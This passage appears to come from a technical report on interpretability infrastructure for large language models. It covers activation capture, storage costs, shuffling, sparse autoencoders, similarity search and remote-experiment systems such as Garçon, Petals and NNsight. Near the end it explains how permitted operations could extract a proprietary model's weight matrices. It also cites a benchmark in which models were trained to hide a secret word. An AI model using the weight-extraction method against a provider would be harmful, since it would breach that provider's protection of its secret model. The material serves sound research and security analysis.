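A background copy works only while the connection to ordinary memory can keep up. On an H100 server, that connection (PCIe) carries roughly 50 GB per second from each GPU. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B takes 4.1 MB per token across all layers, so one GPU could send about 12,000 tokens' worth per second, which is probably more than an eight-GPU server can process with that model. But when Yu and colleagues captured everything, including attention patterns, processing prompts took about seven to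 eight times as long, and a bigger buffer only delayed the slowdown.

DMI-Lib can instead skip some requests when its buffer fills up, which reduced the extra time in one such test from 692% to 56%. This may suit a monitoring service but is risky for research data. One setting drops the newest requests first, so the saved set would contain fewer of the texts that arrived at busy times.

An inference engine can't buffer interventions for later, because the next layer needs the changed activation before it can start. In Yu and colleagues' serving tests, Llama 3.1 8B without capture took about 7 milliseconds per token, or about 0.22 milliseconds for each of its 32 layers. An intervention that pauses the GPU for 0.2 milliseconds at every layer would therefore nearly double the time per token.

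Blum and colleagues avoid the pause by keeping the whole decision on the GPU. In one of their examples, a GPU program compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored direction and writes a yes or no to GPU memory. Programs at layers 15 to 23 read that answer and add a refusal vector if it is yes. Across nine such methods and four models, throughput fell by an average of 1.84%. Running six methods together on Llama 3.1 8B reduced throughput by 9.7%.

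Larger computations still slow inference and take up GPU memory. Running sparse autoencoders on five layers increased the time between tokens by 13.5% to 42.8%, depending on the model. On Llama 3.1 70B, five autoencoders also took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, which cut the number of requests the engine could handle at once from about 50 to 35. Researchers who don't need the autoencoder's output during the run can avoid this overhead by saving the residual stream and running the autoencoder later, if they have room to store the data.

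## Storing activations, recomputing them and searching them

Researchers store activations mainly because they need the same vectors more than once. Sparse autoencoders are the most demanding case, because training one takes billions of vectors. The autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

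Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained theirs to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0.$$

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original, and the second counts the active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Nobody knows in advance which $\lambda$ will be most useful, so researchers train several autoencoders on the same vectors. Gemma Scope, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. The training vectors came from about 200 combinations of site and layer, so each set was used to train about ten published autoencoders on average, plus any used only for tuning the settings.

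Probes need far fewer vectors, but researchers retrain them whenever they change the labels or the probe's design. If the vectors are on disk, the large model has to run only once.

The vectors also need shuffling. A model produces them in the order of the text, so a batch of 4,096 consecutive vectors might come from only four documents. An autoencoder trained on such batches can learn patterns that come from the order of the data.

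### Three arrangements

The first arrangement is to write every vector to disk, shuffle the files and train from them. Later experiments can reuse the files, and the large model's GPUs are free for other work.

The second is a rolling buffer. The model fills a buffer in ordinary memory with, say, two million vectors, and the training program draws random batches from it. When half the vectors have been used, the model runs on new text to replace them and the program shuffles the buffer again. For one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, two million vectors take 66 GB, which fits in a server's memory. The vectors are discarded after use, so another training run requires running the model again.

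The third is to run the model alongside the one being trained on its activations, and pass each batch of activations directly between them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) collected activations this way during training. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. Training used about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, and took 90 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B. Each oracle is the original model with a small set of added weights, so one copy of the model can both produce the activations and be trained to interpret them. Storing the activations would have little benefit because the dataset is so small.

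### One layer of Llama 3.1 405B over a billion tokens

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is $8.1 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token. An NVIDIA H200 GPU can do at most about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per second, and 40% of that is a good rate in practice. A billion tokens then take

$$\frac{10^9 \times 8.1 \times 10^{11}}{0.4 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 570 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

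One layer's residual stream for the same tokens takes about 33 TB at 16 bits, by the size formula given earlier.

If an H200 rents for $3 an hour and cloud object storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, one more run of the model costs about $1,700, while storing the vectors costs about $660 a month. Storage is therefore cheaper if the researcher will need the vectors again within about 2.6 months. These prices are round numbers, and actual prices vary a lot between providers and contracts.

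| What the researcher keeps | Cost of running the model again | Size | Storage per month | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, full pass | $1,700 | 33 TB | $660 | 2.6 months |
| Layer 63 only, pass stopped there | $850 | 33 TB | $660 | 1.3 months |
| One layer at 8 bits | $1,700 | 16 TB | $330 | 5.2 months |
| All 126 layers | $1,700 | 4,100 TB | $83,000 | 15 hours |

The break-even time rises in proportion to the GPU price and falls in proportion to the storage price. At $6 an hour for a GPU and $10 per terabyte for storage, the break-even time for one layer would be more than ten months. The number of tokens doesn't affect the break-even time, because doubling it doubles both the storage and recomputation costs.

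The second row is possible because no layer depends on later ones. A researcher who wants layer 63 can stop the pass there and save half the computation. They can also load only the first 63 layers, which take about 405 GB and fit on four H200s instead of eight. This works for existing text, but a model can't generate new text without its last layers.

The table compares storage with one extra run of the model. If a project needs the vectors $n$ times, storing them saves $n-1$ runs, which multiplies the break-even time by $n-1$. With five training runs, storing one layer breaks even at ten months and storing all 126 layers at two and a half days.

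Keeping every layer is therefore hard to justify on cost, even for a project that needs them all. Such a project could work through the model six layers at a time in 21 runs, storing no more than 200 TB at once. The runs would cost about $19,000 in total if each stopped at the last layer it needed.

### Time and disk speed

A server with eight H200s, running at the same 40% utilization, processes about 3,900 tokens per second, so the billion tokens take 71 hours. Capturing one layer produces 128 MB per second, which a single disk can write. Capturing all 126 layers produces 16 GB per second and requires many disks writing in parallel.

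An autoencoder in training can process activations much faster than the model produces them. Lieberum and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 131,000 features on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each batch of 4,096 vectors took 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 vectors per second. At 32 bits per number, the disks had to deliver about 1.3 GB per second to keep up.

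Llama 3.1 405B has a residual stream 4.6 times as wide, so an autoencoder with the same number of features needs 4.6 times the arithmetic per vector. The same eight chips would process about 20,000 vectors per second, reading 0.65 GB per second, and would finish a billion vectors in 14 hours. If the vectors instead came directly from one model server, the chips would be idle about 80% of the time and the run would take 71 hours.

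One way to use that idle time is to train five autoencoders with different values of $\lambda$ on the same stream. Lieberum and colleagues agree that generating activations on the fly makes sense if researchers know all the settings beforehand, or if they lack disk space or fast disks. They preferred to store activations because they wanted to try new sparsity levels and retrain autoencoders whenever they liked.

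They also make the stronger claim that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and they expect this to hold in general. At the prices assumed here, it doesn't hold for their own model, Gemma 2 9B. Activations for eight billion tokens at one site of the model take up about 110 TB at 32 bits, which costs $2,200 a month to store. Running the model again takes about 100 H200-hours, or $300, so storage becomes more expensive than recomputing after only four days. Gemma 2 9B has 45 times fewer parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but its activation vectors are only 4.6 times shorter, so its activations cost less to recompute relative to their size.

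The difference may arise because Google runs its own hard drives, which probably cost it much less than retail cloud storage, and because the team ran the model at 32-bit precision, which slows it down. Researchers who rent their hardware should redo the calculation before relying on the rule.

Goodfire's capture of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a frontier-scale model, used 480 GPU-hours and produced three billion vectors, which took up 33 TB after compression. Again at $3 per GPU-hour and $20 per TB per month, storing the vectors for 2.2 months costs as much as recomputing them once. This is close to the Llama figure partly by coincidence. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion parameters per token, so if the GPUs were as fast as H200s, they ran at about 11% of their peak. The 40% in the Llama calculation is therefore optimistic for a large mixture-of-experts model, and a lower rate favours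 storage because it makes recomputing more expensive.

Goodfire also saved time by separating text generation from capture. When the training data includes answers written by the model, the engineers can generate the answers first, save them as text and then run the finished text through the model in one pass. This is much faster than capturing activations during token-by-token generation. During the capture run, a separate thread split the mixed batches into individual texts, labelled each vector with its text and position, compressed the data and wrote it to disk.

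### Shuffling terabytes

Shuffling is trivial until the data outgrows one machine's memory. When Anthropic's data did, the team first divided the output among several jobs, and each job read the whole dataset to pick out its share (*The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, 2024). Each added job meant another full read, and shuffling eventually took days. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, the dataset had 100 billion vectors of 1 KB each, or 100 TB.

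The replacement works in passes:

1. Each of $N$ jobs reads a different $1/N$ of the data, shuffles it in memory and deals it into $K$ files.
2. The first file from every job belongs to the first part of the final order, the second file to the second part, and so on. Each part now needs shuffling only within itself.
3. If a part fits in one machine's memory, a job shuffles it and is done. Otherwise the same procedure runs again on that part.

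In Anthropic's example, a job holds 100 GB in memory and writes 100 files, so each pass makes the remaining shuffles 100 times smaller. Two passes can shuffle 10 TB, three can shuffle 1 PB and four can shuffle 100 PB.

Llama's 33 TB requires three passes. Each pass reads and writes all the data, so about 200 TB moves in total, which takes five and a half hours at 10 GB per second.

Lieberum and colleagues shuffled much less, in buckets of about a million activations. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results significantly, but didn't test this. For one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, a bucket takes 33 GB and fits in memory. If the texts are about 1,000 tokens long, a bucket mixes about a thousand of them, and a batch of 4,096 vectors has about four from each. Shuffling the texts before running the model improves the mix further and is easy, because a billion tokens take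 only 4 GB. Without evidence that a full shuffle gives better autoencoders, buckets are the sensible default for a small team.

Reading the shuffled files can be another bottleneck, because each training run needs the full data rate. Lieberum and colleagues put servers between the disks and the training runs. For each site and layer, several servers each read one slice of the data and buffered recent batches. All the training runs for that site and layer requested batches from these servers, so one read from disk could supply many autoencoders. If a run crashed or fell behind, the servers went through the data again to supply what it had missed. Runs going at different speeds didn't necessarily get the same batches in the same order, which makes comparisons between them slightly less exact.

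### What large projects have stored

| Project | Model | Layers | Tokens or vectors | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) | One-layer transformer | One | 100 billion | 100 TB |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All, but three for 27B | 4 to 16 billion per autoencoder | About 22 PB |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | Probably similar | About 110 PB |
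| Goodfire's capture | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | One | 3 billion | 33 TB |

Gemma Scope captured activations at three sites in each layer: the attention heads' outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream. For 8 billion tokens, the activations from one site in one layer of the 9B model filled about 100 TiB, and those from the 2B and 9B models together filled about 17 PiB. Storing the project's full 22 PB in the cloud would cost about $450,000 a month at $20 per terabyte per month. The project also used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

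Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 PB of data for Gemma Scope 2, which it calls, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory to date. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) mostly describes changes from the first release and doesn't restate the number of tokens, so the earlier figure of 4 to 16 billion is the best guide. For instruction-tuned models, the team took user prompts from open datasets, had the models write answers and continued training the existing autoencoders on those conversations.

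The new release also includes tools that work across layers. A crosscoder learns one set of features from several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder learns to reproduce the MLP outputs of many layers from their inputs. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of each model, but trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. They explain that the input to each training step grows with the number of layers, and the parameter count grows with the square of that number.

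Each batch for these tools needs the same tokens from every layer, so the files for all the layers must be stored in the same shuffled order. For Llama 3.1 405B, a batch of 4,096 tokens takes 17 GB across all 126 layers, compared with 134 MB for one layer.

The models in both Google releases are far below frontier scale, as are the seven Qwen models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of each. The largest of the seven has 35 billion parameters. The largest open-weight model with published sparse autoencoders appears to be DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two for R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire also trained an autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking and used it to steer the model, but doesn't mention releasing the autoencoder's weights in its account of the work. The public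 autoencoders for models of this size cover only one layer of one model.

### Smaller archives and what they lose

Gemma Scope stored 22 PB of activations as 32-bit numbers, and 16-bit storage would have halved that. Lieberum and colleagues tested the trained autoencoders at both precisions, rounding the language model's weights as well, and found a negligible difference in how well the reconstructed activations preserved the model's predictions. They didn't train an autoencoder on 16-bit data, so the result only covers using one. Goodfire's compression reduced storage for Kimi K2's activations by about a quarter. Each of the model's residual-stream vectors has 7,168 numbers, so three billion of them would take 43 TB at 16 bits, and Goodfire wrote 33 TB.

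Storing only the active features saves much more space. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* keep the 50 or 100 strongest features for each token. A residual vector from Qwen3.5-27B takes 10,240 bytes at 16 bits per value. At the six bytes per feature counted earlier, 100 features take 600 bytes, so the archive is 17 times smaller, or 34 times smaller with 50 features.

The original vector can't be recovered exactly from the features. Lieberum and colleagues measured the loss by putting the rebuilt vector back into the model and checking how much worse its predictions became. The loss was consistently greater for the residual stream than for attention or MLP outputs. Later layers get all their information through the residual stream, so even small errors there can matter. The autoencoders also did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because their training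 text was mostly English. It is therefore worth measuring the loss on a sample before archiving features for text in other languages.

Some tokens' activations are left out of an autoencoder's training data. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the markers for the start and end of a text, and the Qwen Team filtered out extremely large activations, which often came from the first token. An autoencoder may reconstruct such activations badly, so an archive should keep their full vectors, which adds little to its size. A sparse archive also can't replace the original activations for training a better autoencoder, because it lacks whatever the first autoencoder failed to capture.

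### Precomputed examples

Most people who use stored activations look up a feature and read a precomputed list of the passages where it is most active, without ever downloading a vector.

Anthropic's system did this for millions of features over 100 million tokens, using activations already saved in Amazon's cloud storage. Each job processed one slice of the text and one slice of the features. For each feature, the job kept the $K$ tokens with the highest activation and ten times as many randomly chosen tokens on which the feature was active. A second round of jobs merged the results. The random tokens matter because the strongest examples can make a feature look more specific than it is.

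To display an example, the system also needs the feature's strength on the surrounding words. In the first version, each job loaded the vectors around its features' examples, which were scattered across the whole dataset. Anthropic added another pass that reads the data in order and copies the needed vectors into one file per group of features, so the final jobs could read only those files, compute the strengths and write the results for the website.

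The finished examples take much less space than the activations. Storing 20 passages of 128 tokens for each of a million features takes about 15 GB, with each token stored as a token number and a strength. The activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B over the same 100 million tokens take 3.3 TB.

Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts feature pages of this kind, including pages for Gemma Scope and for autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Programs can also use its data, for example to get a written label for each active feature. Most independent researchers can't easily run DeepSeek R1, so Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* offers databases of the strongest examples for each feature.

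These databases cover only text that someone has already run through a model. To find out which features are active in a new prompt, a researcher has to run the model on it to get its activations. Researchers can use live tools such as NDIF's Workbench for this.

### Searching by similarity

Researchers can also search stored vectors directly, without training an autoencoder. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built an index of activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, storing a short piece of the surrounding text with each vector. Their system, HARP, takes an activation, finds the most similar stored ones and uses a language model to identify what their texts have in common.

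The index has about 26 million vectors from some 3,900 documents. The autoencoder used for comparison was trained on 8 billion, about 300 times as many. At 16 bits per number, the vectors alone take about 186 GB. Using 16 bits rather than 32 caused no measurable loss in search quality. The index runs on one machine using Milvus, a vector database, and DiskANN, a search method that keeps most of its data on an SSD. DiskANN links each vector to similar ones. A search follows these links towards the closest matches instead of comparing the query with all 26 million vectors, so it can miss a few matches.

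Searching raw activations mostly returns uninformative matches, because all the vectors share large components that have little to do with the text's content. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore subtract the average activation from every vector and remove the ten directions of greatest variation from each query. The search can also skip vectors from punctuation and common words.

To list the concepts in an activation $a$, the language model reads the closest passages and looks for a theme, such as music. It averages the matching vectors to get a direction $u$ of length one and removes that direction:

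$$a' = (I - uu^\top)\,a.$$

It then searches again with $a'$. If passages about music still come up, the direction was incomplete and the language model tries a better one. Otherwise it moves on to the next theme.

HARP's results against an activation oracle and a Gemma Scope autoencoder were:

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
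| Find the user's gender, as assumed by the model | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Detect a given concept | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detect it among closely related texts | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |

The last two rows show the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. In the first task, the models had been trained to hint at a word without saying it, and a guess counted as correct if its meaning was close enough to that word's. According to the abstract, HARP outperforms both alternatives at revealing secrets, but the oracle did better on secret words.

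Only some of these results are evidence for the index. For concept detection, HARP builds its direction from 25 sentences that the language model writes and runs through Gemma, and it uses the same method for the gender task. Those scores mainly show that a simple contrast between sentences works well, and researchers can compute that contrast without storing anything.

The secret-word task does depend on the index, and a single search came within seven points of an oracle that needed training. Listing the concepts in a passage also depends on the index. HARP beat both alternatives at this on Wikipedia paragraphs and on summaries of bills before the US Congress, but it did poorly on the bills until the researchers added legal texts to the index, which had few. They made no comparable addition for the autoencoder. Being able to extend an index without retraining is an advantage, but someone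 has to notice the gap first.

Searching also moves computation from training to use. HARP allows up to 25 rounds of tool calls to list the concepts in one activation, whereas an autoencoder needs one quick calculation. An index is therefore better suited to a researcher examining a few hundred activations than to a monitor that checks every token.

An index of this size would be affordable even for Llama 3.1 405B. Running 26 million tokens through the model takes about 15 GPU-hours at the rate assumed earlier, which is about two hours on an eight-GPU server and costs $45. One layer's vectors take up 850 GB, which fits on one SSD. But each new query requires a new activation, so users would still need someone to run the model for them.

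## Sending the experiment to the model

A researcher who relies on someone else's copy of a model has to move something over a network: the weights, the activations or the experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran some of their tests over a connection that carried about 60 MB per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 405B gives these times:

| What crosses the network, at 16 bits per number | Size | Time |
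|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 810 GB | 3.75 hours |
| Attention patterns, all layers | 32 GB | 9 minutes |
| MLP neurons, all layers | 13.4 GB | 3.7 minutes |
| Residual stream, all layers | 4.1 GB | 69 seconds |
| Vocabulary scores for every token | 257 MB | 4.3 seconds |
| Residual stream, one layer | 33 MB | 0.5 seconds |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | Only the network's delay |

The prompt and the instructions for computing the probe score take up a few kilobytes. If the researcher wants only the score, it makes sense to send the instructions to the machine that holds the model and get one number back. In this approach, called deferred execution, the researcher writes the experiment first and the software runs it later, possibly on another machine.

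Downloading activations is still reasonable when several experiments will use the same ones. Downloading one layer's activations for a million tokens takes nine minutes, and a researcher can then train twenty probes on them without occupying the GPUs that hold the model.

### Garçon

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system for remote experiments. Anthropic built it because its largest models no longer fitted on one computer, where researchers could use notebooks and PyTorch hooks. A researcher starts a server by giving it a name and a model's location, and the software works out how many GPUs it needs. The researcher then connects from a notebook and attaches Python functions to named points in the model. Anthropic calls these functions probes, but they work like PyTorch hooks and aren't classifiers.

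A library called cloudpickle packs the functions into bytes and sends them to the server. The server runs one process per GPU. One process receives the request and passes it to the others, they all run it in step, and the first process collects the results. Garçon itself was only about 1,000 lines of code, although it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing software.

Functions that run on the server can reduce the data before sending it over the network. Anthropic used this to find the texts that activate each MLP neuron most strongly. A function kept the ten highest activations for each neuron and updated them as the model processed potentially millions of examples. For a million tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, the neuron activations would fill 13.4 TB and take 62 hours to send at 60 MB per second. A list of the top ten for each of its 6.7 million neurons would fill about 0.4 GB.

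By the end of 2021, Anthropic was using Garçon for essentially all of its interpretability work, including work on small models. Servers for popular models stayed running, so researchers didn't have to wait for a model to load before each experiment.

Users who send arbitrary code to a server have to be trusted, because their code can do whatever the server's own program can do, such as read files, change the weights or use up the memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore consider it unsafe for users to share a Garçon server, and write that each user has to start a separate copy of the model. Elhage and colleagues write instead that the server keeps each connection's saved data separate so that several people can use it. Their account is first-hand, so it is probably the better guide to what Anthropic did. But Garçon's users were colleagues at one company, and a public service can't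 assume that its users are trustworthy.

### Petals

Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues presented in 2023, leaves the user's code on the user's machine. Each volunteer hosts some of a model's layers, and the residual stream passes from one volunteer's machine to the next. The user can change the residual stream after layer 30 by getting it from the volunteer's machine, editing it and sending it on to layer 31. Nobody else has to run the user's code, which is a simpler protection than a shared server can offer.

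The drawback is the amount of data transferred. With a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, the user sends the embeddings, receives the residual stream at the chosen layer, sends back the edited version and receives the final vectors. Each of these four transfers is 33 MB, so at 60 MB per second they take 2.2 seconds per run. For a patching experiment that tries each of the 126 layers in a separate run, the transfers take about four and a half minutes. Many home connections upload far more slowly. At 2.5 MB per second, each upload takes 13 seconds.

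Generating text requires much smaller transfers, only 32 KB in each direction for each new token. But generation has to pause at every token until the user's machine responds. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 500 tokens takes 25 seconds longer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with NDIF, the shared service that runs NNsight experiments. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but Petals was much slower at interventions.

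Petals can return the residual stream between layers, but not the activations of neurons inside an MLP. A user who wants to change those activations has to host the layer containing them with customised code. One layer of Llama 3.1 405B has about 3.2 billion parameters, or 6.4 GB at 16 bits, which fits on many consumer GPUs.

### NNsight's recorded experiments

NNsight, like Garçon, runs the experiment beside the model, but its original version sent a description of the calculation instead of Python functions. The user writes the experiment inside a Python `with` block. In a forum post, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, NNsight's developers say they considered an interface like that of Penzai, a Google DeepMind library, but thought `with` blocks were easier to use.

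The experiment that turned "truth" into "lie" looks like this:

```python
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]
last_matrix = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    last_matrix.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = lm.output.save()
```

Here `layers[16]` is the seventeenth layer, and `down_proj` is the last matrix of its MLP, which takes the neurons' activations as input.

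In the original design, Python runs the lines inside the block before the model runs, so there are no activations to change yet. `last_matrix.input` returns a proxy, an object that stands in for the future tensor. NNsight redefines Python's basic operations for proxies, so assigning 10 to three positions adds a step to a graph without calculating anything. The library does the same for all 217 of PyTorch's fundamental tensor operations.

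When the block ends, the graph is complete. NNsight can run it locally or send it to a server as JSON. Researchers can also save the JSON file, track changes to it and run it again later.

The user's computer never needs the model's weights. NNsight downloads the model's configuration and builds an empty copy with the right modules and shapes but no weights, so a laptop can prepare an experiment for Llama 3.1 405B.

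### Getters, setters and cycles

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define the intervention graph in terms of the model's computation graph, which they write as $C = (V, A, E)$. The nodes in $V$ are values, such as activations. The nodes in $A$ are operations, which in NNsight are PyTorch modules. The edges in $E$ connect values to the operations that use them, and operations to the values they produce.

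The user's intervention is a second graph of the same kind, $C' = (V', A', E')$. Two sets of edges connect it to the model:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A.$$

The edges in $\mathcal{G}$ are getters, each of which passes a value from the model to one of the user's operations. The edges in $\mathcal{S}$ are setters, each of which passes a value from the user's graph to one of the model's operations, replacing the original value. Connecting the two graphs is called interleaving. An experiment may contain several interventions, and the intervention graph contains all of them.

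The three-neuron experiment has two getters and one setter:

1. A getter takes the 14,336 neuron activations of the seventeenth layer to an operation that replaces three values.
2. The operation puts 10 at positions 394, 5,490 and 8,929 for the last token and outputs the edited activations.
3. A setter takes the edited activations to the MLP's last matrix, and the model computes its remaining 15 layers from there.
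4. A getter takes the model's final output to a save operation.

Activation patching uses the same parts. In another example from the paper, Llama 3.1 8B processes two prompts together, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". A getter copies the residual stream at the last token of "Colosseum" after the sixth layer, and a setter puts it at the last token of "Louvre". The model's prediction for the Louvre prompt changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

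An intervention can't use a value that the model hasn't computed yet. Suppose a researcher wants to read the residual stream after layer 20 and use it to change layer 5. Layer 20 depends on layer 5, so neither could be computed first. To rule this out, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues require that for every getter $(v_i, a'_j)$ and setter $(v'_k, a_l)$ in an intervention, no path leads from $a_l$ to $v_i$ or from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$. The example is invalid because the model has a path from layer 5 ($a_l$) to the output of layer 20 ($v_i$).

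The rule has to apply to each intervention separately. If it applied to the whole experiment, it would forbid the three-neuron example, which changes the seventeenth layer and then reads the final output. That experiment has no cycle, because nothing from the final output goes back into the model.

A researcher can put a value from layer 20 into layer 5 by running the model twice, reading layer 20 in the first run and changing layer 5 in the second. NNsight can group both runs into a session, which sends them as one request and keeps the layer 20 value on the server.

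To run a graph, NNsight attaches PyTorch hooks to the modules that the experiment uses. When the model reaches one of these modules, the hook runs the part of the graph that depends on it. If the model is split across GPUs, every GPU gets the full graph. NDIF joins the pieces of an activation before the user's operations run and splits the result again afterwards, so the user can refer to neuron 10,000 without working out which GPU holds it.

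### Saving values and checking shapes

NNsight deletes each value in the graph as soon as no remaining operation needs it. Calling `.save()` on a value adds an operation that never finishes using it, so NNsight keeps the value and the server returns it to the user.

What the user saves therefore determines how much data crosses the network. The three-neuron example saves the model's whole output, which includes a score for every vocabulary entry at every token. For a four-word prompt, the scores come to about a megabyte. For 1,000 tokens they would take 257 MB, the same as for the 405B model. If the researcher only wants to know the next token, the server can pick it:

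```python
    token = lm.output["logits"][0, -1].argmax().save()
```

This returns a single number. A session can also train a probe on the server and return only the probe, so the activations never leave the cluster.

A mistake in a remote experiment may surface only after a long wait, so NNsight can check tensor shapes beforehand. It uses PyTorch's FakeTensors, which have a shape and a data type but no data. NNsight passes one through the empty model to find the shape at every module, then tries the user's operations on these shapes while building the graph.

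The paper's sample code for training a probe on Llama 3.1 405B contains an error that a shape check should catch. It gives the probe an input width of 4,096, which is right for the 8B model, but the 405B model's residual stream is 16,384 wide. A shape check can't detect when an experiment edits the wrong neuron or layer, because the shapes still match.

### What is awkward to record

Suppose a researcher wants to add a steering vector only when a probe score is above 0.5. In ordinary Python, this takes an `if` statement. While NNsight is recording, the score is a proxy without a value, so Python can't evaluate the condition. The graph has to contain the condition and the steps that depend on it, so NNsight added special blocks for conditions and loops. For a case this simple, the researcher can also multiply the vector by the result of the comparison, which is 1 or 0.

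Python's `list` and `print` also need replacements, because they would run during recording and never receive the real values. The paper's probe-training code imports NNsight's `list` and `log` instead. Functions from other libraries can fail for the same reason if they require an actual number.

Debugging is difficult because Python has finished running the block by the time the model starts. A debugger can't pause at the line that edits the neurons and show their activations. Printing the proxy shows a description of a graph node. If the result is wrong but all the shapes are right, the researcher has to add logging or save more values and run the experiment again.

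### Running the user's own code

NNsight's developers have since replaced the recording step. In version 0.6.2 of *nnsight*, the library captures the source code of the block as a syntax tree, a structured form of the program, and skips the block itself. It then runs the captured code in a separate thread alongside the model. The three-neuron experiment now works like this:

1. The thread reaches `last_matrix.input` and waits.
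2. The model computes up to the last matrix of the seventeenth layer's MLP. A hook then passes the real activations to the thread.
3. The thread sets three of them to 10, continues to `lm.output` and waits again.
4. The model computes the remaining layers from the edited activations, and another hook passes the final output to the thread, which saves it.

Version 0.8.4 of *nnsight* works the same way from the user's point of view. Users write ordinary Python, and reading a module's output gives them a real tensor once execution reaches that module.

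This removes most of the awkwardness of recording. An `if` statement can depend on an activation because the activation exists when Python reaches the statement. Ordinary loops, lists and functions from other libraries also work. Users can still call `scan()` to check shapes without running the full model.

Version 0.6.2 can also read values inside a module, which plain hooks can't do. Its `.source` feature rewrites the module's `forward` method so that users can access each operation in it. In GPT-2, for example, they can read the output of the function that computes attention, which isn't a module. This doesn't help with a fused kernel, whose intermediate values never reach Python.

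The main disadvantage is that the user now has to write the lines in the order in which the model runs. In a recorded graph, each operation belonged to a module, so a user could ask for layer 5 and then for layer 2. With a thread, the same code waits for layer 5, and by then the model has already passed layer 2. According to the documentation, this causes a deadlock, for which it also lists an error message.

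Loops over generated tokens have a similar problem. In version 0.6.2, a loop without an upper limit waits forever for another token, so any code after it in the same block never runs. Setting a limit fixes this, as does putting the later code in a separate block with its own thread.

A recorded graph also made it easier for a server to plan the run. The graph listed every module the experiment would use, so a server could have determined in advance that it needed nothing after layer 20, for example, and stopped there. With ordinary Python, which modules the experiment uses may depend on an activation the model hasn't computed yet. Saved code is also probably less durable than a saved graph, since its behaviour can change with the versions of Python and the libraries on the server.

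### Whether strangers can safely share a model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that NDIF could let many users share one copy of a model because, unlike Garçon, it didn't run arbitrary code. The argument is sound if the server accepts only a fixed list of tensor operations, none of which can open a file or contact another computer. A graph of these operations can still request an enormous tensor or a very long training loop, so the server also needs limits on memory and time.

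This argument doesn't apply to the newer design. A fixed list of tensor operations can't represent arbitrary Python, so a remote run presumably sends the captured code itself. Unless the server restricts it, that code can do the same damage as a function sent to Garçon.

A server can inspect source code before running any of it, whereas unpacking the functions that Garçon packed with cloudpickle can itself run code. But inspection alone is a weak defence, because Python offers many indirect ways to reach a forbidden function. A public service also needs to isolate the process that runs the code, for example by cutting off its access to the network and other users' data. This is harder than isolating an ordinary program, because the experiment needs fast access to the model's activations in GPU memory. The package pages for versions 0.6.2 and 0.8.4 don't describe any such restrictions, so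 the case for safety now depends on how NDIF isolates its users.

Even the original graph wouldn't have kept a model's weights secret, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that users can't access the parameters directly and suggest that companies could adopt the system for proprietary models. If a user can set the input of a weight matrix $W$ and save its output, an input of 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else gives column $i$ of $W$ as the output. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, a 16,384-token prompt has one token for each column, so a single run would reveal an entire query matrix using only permitted operations.

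This is harmless for open-weight models, but a company with a secret model would have to restrict which activations users can change and save, whether it accepted graphs or code.

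## NDIF and eDIF as shared public services

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs researchers' NNsight experiments on large open-weight models free of charge. A team led by David Bau at Northeastern University develops NDIF with a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides the computers. A smaller European service, eDIF, ran the same software in a 2025 pilot.

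### Hardware and models

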